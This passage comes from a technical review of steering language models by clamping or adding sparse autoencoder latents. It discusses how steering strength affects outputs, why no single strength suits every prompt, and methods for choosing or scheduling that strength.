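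If the response is a straight line, $T$ equals $\alpha$ for every $\varepsilon$. The researchers say the local estimate breaks down when $T$ and $\alpha$ differ by more than half of $\alpha$. They also report how often the push changes the model's top choice for the first token of the answer.

They set $\varepsilon$ to 1, 2 and 5 times each latent's maximum activation on their evaluation prompts. They chose one group of latents with a statistical test of importance, and the other by taking the latents with the largest regression coefficients for predicting the answer's log-probability. The ranges below cover the four models.

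| | 1 times the maximum | 5 times the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice changes, importance test | 5% to 22% | 30% to 68% |
| Top choice changes, regression | 2% to 7% | 15% to 34% |
| Local estimate breaks down, importance test | 4% to 24% | 65% to 74% |
| Local estimate breaks down, regression | 7% to 15% | 39% to 60% |

At the maximum, the local estimate is usually good, with a median ratio of $T$ to $\alpha$ between 0.97 and 1.01. At five times the maximum, it fails for most latents in the first group and about half in the second. Ranking latents by local slope also matches their measured effects less well at large pushes, so different latents have the largest effects. A latent's effect at high strength is therefore often not a scaled-up version of its effect at natural strength.

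The study probably understates the problem for clamping. It adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt, while a clamp acts at every token. $T$ also averages the effects of a push in each direction, which hides any damage that both directions cause. Suppose a push of $\varepsilon$ changes $F$ by $0.1\,\varepsilon - 0.05\,\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the positive push lowers $F$ by 0.75 and the negative push lowers it by 1.75. $T$ is then 0.1, the same as the local slope, even though extrapolating from that slope would give a rise of 0.5 for the positive push.

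A response can also curve without the model doing anything different. Even if each unit of strength adds the same amount to an answer's log-odds, its log-probability levels off as the answer becomes nearly certain. The local estimate would become inaccurate in that case too.

Clamping a latent can also activate a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary text. Suppose that a unit in a later layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 8)$, where $a$ is the activation of a latent with a natural maximum of 5. On ordinary text, this unit always outputs zero and has no effect. When the latent is clamped to 10 times its maximum, the unit outputs 42 and could dominate the result. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions can activate "hidden pathways" of this kind. The paper calls such departures from natural activations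 pernicious and distinguishes them from harmless departures in directions that later layers ignore.

No amount of ordinary text would reveal the unit in this example. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observations of a model on natural prompts don't determine how it responds to a push in a direction in which those prompts never vary. In their experiments, about 99.9% of the length of a typical push was outside the space that the observed prompts covered. Such a high figure was almost inevitable, since each group had at most eleven prompts and could cover at most ten dimensions out of thousands. A large corpus would cover far more directions, but it still wouldn't contain any activations above the natural maximum, so it can't show how the model behaves there.

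Researchers currently have no reliable way to tell from a successful clamp which kind of departure it involved. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives one reason: in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason, so researchers have no known answers against which to check a proposed test.

### Labels based on the strongest activations

A related objection is that the Golden Gate Bridge latent could do something other than what its label describes at the low values it usually has. Soon after Anthropic published its results, one reader pointed out that most text that activates the latent does so weakly, and that by Anthropic's own ratings a typical passage of this kind is irrelevant to the bridge. Anthropic chose the label from the strongest activations and then tested it at ten times the maximum. If a typical activation is a tenth of the maximum,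 the test used a value a hundred times the typical one.

Templeton and colleagues found that some weak activations look unrelated to the latent's label. For example, their transit infrastructure latent is weakly active on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use. Among other explanations, they suggest that weak activations may represent less central examples or lower confidence, or that the autoencoder may separate concepts imperfectly.

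In the same online discussion, another reader replied that strong activations matter more to the model's predictions, because removing them increases its prediction error more than removing weak ones does. Templeton and colleagues likewise say that the largest activations affect behaviour most. On this view, weighting each activation by its size is better than looking at the median. If a latent has an activation of 0.5 on 90 tokens and 5 on 10 tokens, the median is 0.5, but the ten strong activations make up 53% of the total activation.

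This is a good reason to base a label on strong activations, but even according to the reply, weak ones have some effect. A latent could contribute to one computation when strongly active and to several others when weakly active alongside different latents. The reply also doesn't cover values above the maximum. A model that relies on a latent at an activation of 5 may process an activation of 50 differently.

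Clamping a latent to high values can't show what it does at its median activation. Researchers could instead set it to zero only on tokens where it is weakly active and check which predictions get worse. If those predictions are unrelated to bridges, the bridge label describes only part of what the latent does.

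## Why no single strength suits every prompt, and how one is chosen

A strength that gives a good answer to one question can leave another answer unchanged and turn a third into gibberish. The Eiffel Tower project ran into this with two prompts before it did any systematic sweep:

| Coefficient | Multiple of the natural maximum | "Who are you?" | "Give me some ideas for starting a business" |
|---|---|---|---|
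| 8 | 1.7 | The model pretends to be a large metal structure | No obvious effect, except perhaps a leaning towards French food and culture |
| 11 | 2.3 | Repetitive gibberish | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

Neither coefficient suits both prompts, although a value between them might.

### Why the best strength depends on the prompt

The answer to "Who are you?" almost has to start with "I am" and a name or description, and the tower fits there grammatically. The business question is more open, but most words in a good answer are about other subjects, such as shops and customers. Words about the tower probably start out less likely there and need a stronger clamp to appear.

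The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues shows how much this can matter. In the earlier example, the next token is "the", "bridge" or "Golden", with $M$ values of 0, 2 and 3. The two concept words might start with a combined probability of 10% on one prompt and 0.1% on another.

| Concept words start at | Strength 1.7 | Strength 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | "the" 17%, "bridge" 51%, "Golden" 31% | "the" 0.3%, "bridge" 25%, "Golden" 75% |
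| 0.1% | "the" 96%, "bridge" 3%, "Golden" 2% | "the" 27%, "bridge" 18%, "Golden" 55% |

At a strength of 1.7, the output for the first prompt mixes ordinary and concept words, while the output for the second is nearly unaffected. At 3.3, the first output has no ordinary words left, and the second is now the mixture. The two Eiffel Tower prompts follow the same pattern.

Nobody has measured the starting probabilities on those two prompts, so this explanation is a guess. A long list of business ideas has many more places where the tower could come up than a short self-description does, which suggests the opposite. Some of the difference could also be chance, since the comparison uses only a handful of sampled answers.

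Averaging over prompts hides these differences, which limit how well any fixed strength can work. Suppose the top of each prompt's useful range is 1.4 times the bottom, and the centres of these ranges are spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) over a factor of 2. The best fixed strength then works for $\log 1.4 / \log 2$, or just under half, of the prompts.

### Anthropic-style steering on Llama

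For their attempt to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B, Ronge and colleagues used public autoencoders for all 32 layers. They call their intervention clamping, but their list of settings has the coefficient multiply the latent's vector directly, which makes it adding. Three of their latents responded to strength in unexpected ways:

| Latent's label | Prompt | Coefficient | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
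| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 0 | A margarita |
| | | 5 | Coffee |
| | | 6 | Hot tea, and only then coffee |
| | | 8 | Hot tea first again, with faulty syntax |
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | 0 | Baseball |
| | | 1 | Soccer, then basketball |
| | | 2 | Tennis, then other sports |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | 0 | Hummingbird |
| | | 2, 5 and 10 | American robin |

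The usable coefficient also differed between latents. A latent for coffee in general worked at 2, one for grief and regret at 10, and one for phrases like "would have" at 15. Some other coffee latents had no visible effect below 10. For a latent about lists, the researchers used 15 on a prompt about photosynthesis but 5 on the prompt "Let us talk about".

I wouldn't read much into the detour through soccer. The researchers sampled with a fixed random seed, so each cell of the table is one draw. When two words have similar probabilities, a tiny shift in either can change which one is drawn, even if the latent doesn't favour soccer. The next-token probabilities for "soccer" and "tennis" at each coefficient would settle this. The pigeon result is harder to dismiss, because the robin appeared at all three coefficients.

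They found that steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to cause chaos in early layers and had little influence in late ones, a judgment they based on reading examples. Part of this difference may come from using a coefficient that isn't scaled to the length of the residual stream vector. If that length roughly equals the layer number, a coefficient of 5 has a relative strength of 1 at layer 5 but only 0.17 at layer 30.

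Their evidence on context is mostly about what activates a latent. For example, a latent labelled for wine and coffee doesn't activate on the word "coffee" alone but does on "cup of poison". This is a good reason to distrust labels, but it doesn't show much about how the best strength varies between prompts.

They also object to Anthropic's range of −5 to 5, because stable benchmark scores show only that a strength does no harm. The scores might have stayed stable because the latents hardly affected the model's output. This is a fair point about the benchmark, but Anthropic also measured large shifts in political answers within that range.

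### Choosing one value by eye

The simplest way to choose a strength is to try a few values and read the output. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) did this in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* for MAIRA-2, which drafts the findings section of chest X-ray reports. They tried coefficients of 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 15, 25, 50 and 100 and settled on 10 and −10 for all latents. The average residual stream vector in their data has a length of about 22, so 10 is a relative strength of about 0.45, close to the best value for the Eiffel Tower latent.

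They then used latents with reliable labels to steer the model on 7,906 X-ray studies, and a language model judged the changes in each report. About 35% of the reports didn't change. For any latent, at most 11.3% of reports changed only in the intended content. Unintended changes were more common than intended ones and sometimes medically serious. For example, steering with a latent labelled as notifying someone of findings by telephone added a mention of a collapsed lung to one report, but no mention of a telephone call.

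A coefficient of 10 may have been too weak for the unchanged reports and too strong for the ones with invented findings. The full evaluation used only one strength in each direction, so its results can't distinguish a poorly chosen strength from problems with the latents themselves. Some unchanged reports were also already correct. If a report already describes fluid around both lungs, clamping a latent for that fluid wouldn't add a new finding.

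### Searching with a score

In a sweep, researchers try a range of strengths and choose one using a score, such as the harmonic mean, instead of judging the outputs by eye. They can set the range based on the length of the residual stream vector, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did. The crowding measure from *Look Before You Steer* might help researchers decide which latents to try first, but it doesn't predict which strength to use.

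The main problem in choosing a strength is noise in the scores. The Eiffel Tower project used 50 answers at each coefficient, which took 150 calls to the judge and was too few to locate the peak. Even with 400 answers and 1,200 judge calls per coefficient, two averages have to differ by 0.14 standard deviations to be told apart, or 0.08 if the standard deviation is about 0.6.

A grid becomes impractical when several latents each need their own strength. Ten values for each of eight latents would make 100 million combinations. For that case the project used Bayesian optimisation, which works as follows:

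1. Try a combination of strengths on one prompt and score the answer.
2. Fit a smooth surface to all the scores so far, with an estimate of how uncertain it is at each point.
3. Try next a combination where the surface is high or very uncertain.
4. At every fifth step, retest the combination that the surface currently ranks best, so that one lucky answer doesn't decide the result.

Many answers have a harmonic mean of zero, which gives the search no information about which strengths to try next. For those answers, the project added a small penalty based on how repetitive the text was and how improbable it was under the unsteered model. The search inherits the biases of its score, which may be why its small gain over steering one latent came with slightly weaker expression of the concept. It also still looks for one set of strengths for all prompts.

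### Using the latent's own activations

*CorrSteer* chooses steering coefficients without searching over values. It uses a set of answers marked as successes or failures, ideally about 4,000. In each layer, it picks the latent whose activation correlates best with success and sets the coefficient to that latent's mean activation on the successful answers. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5% and refusals of harmful requests on the HarmBench test from 46.6% to 73.8%. On the math test GSM8K, average accuracy fell from 54.4% to 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 24 points between runs. The paper attributes this to different steps of a calculation needing different steering.

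A sweep on one run tested whether the rule picks a good value, by multiplying all the coefficients by a common factor:

| Factor | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

*CorrSteer* presents a factor of 1 as the best trade-off. A factor of 1 is clearly better than 1.5, which only adds wrongful refusals, but not clearly better than 0.5, which lowers correct refusals by 6 points and wrongful ones by 12. At a factor of 2 the model collapsed, though MMLU accuracy alone would barely have shown it.

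The rule's value was therefore between half and two-thirds of the strength that caused collapse. The rule doesn't guarantee this margin, because a latent's mean activation doesn't indicate how large a change the later layers can take before the output collapses. The rule also sometimes needs manual adjustment. The method normally uses the latent's highest activation across an answer's tokens, but this made the coefficients too large for long calculations, so the researchers switched to the average. Using the same averaging on HarmBench reduced refusals to zero.

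### Finding collapse first

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose choosing the strength in two steps. The first is to find the largest strength before clear degeneration, meaning that a few tokens get almost all the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt. The second is to search below that strength for the one that brings out the concept most while keeping a measure of quality, such as prediction error on ordinary text, within a chosen limit.

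The rule follows from their theory of why output collapses, and they haven't compared the rule with other ways of choosing a strength. Its first step takes little work, because a researcher can run a few unrelated prompts and check whether their next-token probabilities are becoming alike, without generating or judging any text.

The strength chosen in the second step depends heavily on the budget. In the *CorrSteer* sweep, the first step rules out a factor of 2. If the budget allows a loss of one point on MMLU, factors of 1 and 1.5 both qualify and tie on correct refusals. If it allows 10% wrongful refusals, the choice is 0.5. The limit from the first step also varies between prompts. A researcher who kept the Eiffel Tower latent below the point where "Who are you?" breaks down might never reach the strength required for the business question.

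### Strengths that adapt to the text

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from their theory that the strength should adapt to the prompt. A clamp already does this to a small degree, since it pushes less where the latent is active. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), from Apple and the Autonomous University of Barcelona, goes further by computing a scaling factor for each token and layer, so that steering is strong only where it detects unwanted behaviour. Adding this to existing steering methods reduced toxic text with less harm to the model's usefulness than applying those methods at a uniform strength. This approach suits removing something from the text, but what the detector should look for is less obvious when the aim is to bring the Eiffel Tower into an unrelated text.

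Another approach, Dynamic Activation Composition, measures the effect of steering at every step. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes the method as comparing the probabilities of only the most likely next tokens, without steering and with strong trial steering, and calculating the coefficient from the comparison. This requires extra computation for each token.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering towards compassion with a fixed coefficient lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 once the coefficient reached 4. Two methods that move the activation vector towards a target position along the steering direction produced answers no longer than the comparison model's. For honesty, answer length stayed stable as the coefficient rose.

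### Strengths that fade during the answer

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, argues that constant strength is a poor way to steer multi-step reasoning. With a reasoning latent in Gemma 2 2B, a constant coefficient of 600 produced "Since Since Since", and 200 preserved some accuracy but still did poorly. Xie instead starts high and reduces the coefficient with each generated token $t$:

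$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k$$

With a starting coefficient of $\alpha = 400$, and with $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the coefficient is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. After each push, Xie rescales the vector to its original length.

| GSM8K accuracy | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.4% |
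| Fading push along one latent | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| One word added to the prompt ("Since" or "to") | 18.4% | 51.6% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 69.7% |

The gains over no steering are large, but adding one word to the prompt produces nearly the same gains. The strong steering at the start probably determines the first word, and the model then continues mostly without steering. Xie plots the scores for constant steering but doesn't give a number for the gain over it. The best decay rate also differed between test sets, and Xie reports the best scores from that comparison as the main results. If Xie chose the rate using the same questions used for scoring, the results somewhat overstate how well the method works.

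A property that has to last for the whole answer needs a strength that doesn't fade. For instructions about format, such as writing everything in capitals, Xie kept the strength constant. One latent then produced correct capitals in 82% of answers, compared with 70% for an explicit instruction. A model that is supposed to keep mentioning a bridge presumably needs a lasting strength too.

*One Token Can Be Enough* defines several simpler schedules: a constant coefficient for the first few positions and none afterwards, a linear decline to zero, and an exponential decline. If the intervention is a clamp, the program has to skip it once the schedule ends, because clamping the latent to zero would still suppress it.

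Varying the strength can also hurt performance. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small controller to choose which latent to steer at each token, always with the same coefficient. The researchers then replaced that coefficient with three varying ones, based on the length of the residual stream vector, the latent's natural activation, or the controller's own estimate of how well things were going. Scores fell by 5 to 8 points on HarmBench and by 14 to 15 on GSM8K. The researchers attribute this to the controller having learned to pick latents that work at the fixed strength. The result is therefore evidence against changing the strength after training, but it doesn't show how a controller trained with varying strengths would perform.

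### Lower temperature and a repetition penalty

Another option is to keep the strength fixed and change the sampling settings. The Eiffel Tower project lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 and added a repetition penalty of 1.1. These changes reduced repetition and improved fluency and instruction following, with no loss of the concept.

A temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities and rescales them, so a token that was 10 times less likely than the most likely token becomes 100 times less likely. This removes many odd words, but it can also suppress a concept word that steering has only just made plausible, and by itself it tends to encourage loops. The repetition penalty counters loops by dividing the score of every token already in the text, if positive, by 1.1. A token with a score of 22 drops to 20, which cuts its odds by a factor of about 7. This ends the loop if the token was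 1 point ahead of the next word, but if it was 10 points ahead, the model keeps repeating it because it is still 8 points ahead.

At clamping strengths near the edge of the useful range, the repetition penalty may fix the problem, because preventing the first few repeats could keep the model out of a self-reinforcing loop. The improvement in instruction following fits this explanation, although the judge may simply have marked repetitive answers down on both scores. At strengths where the output has thoroughly collapsed, the penalty can only reduce the repetition, since it forces the model to use different words without restoring the influence of the prompt.

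Wu and colleagues decided against a repetition penalty in AXBENCH because ordinary users often don't set one. Ronge and colleagues used a related penalty throughout, which may be why the first problem with their coffee latent was bad syntax instead of repeated text. Comparisons of breaking points between studies should account for such penalties.

The project tested the new settings at a strength it had already chosen, so it is unknown whether they widen the range of useful strengths. Repeating the sweep with the new settings would show this, if it also measured something a repetition penalty can't improve directly, such as accuracy on maths problems.
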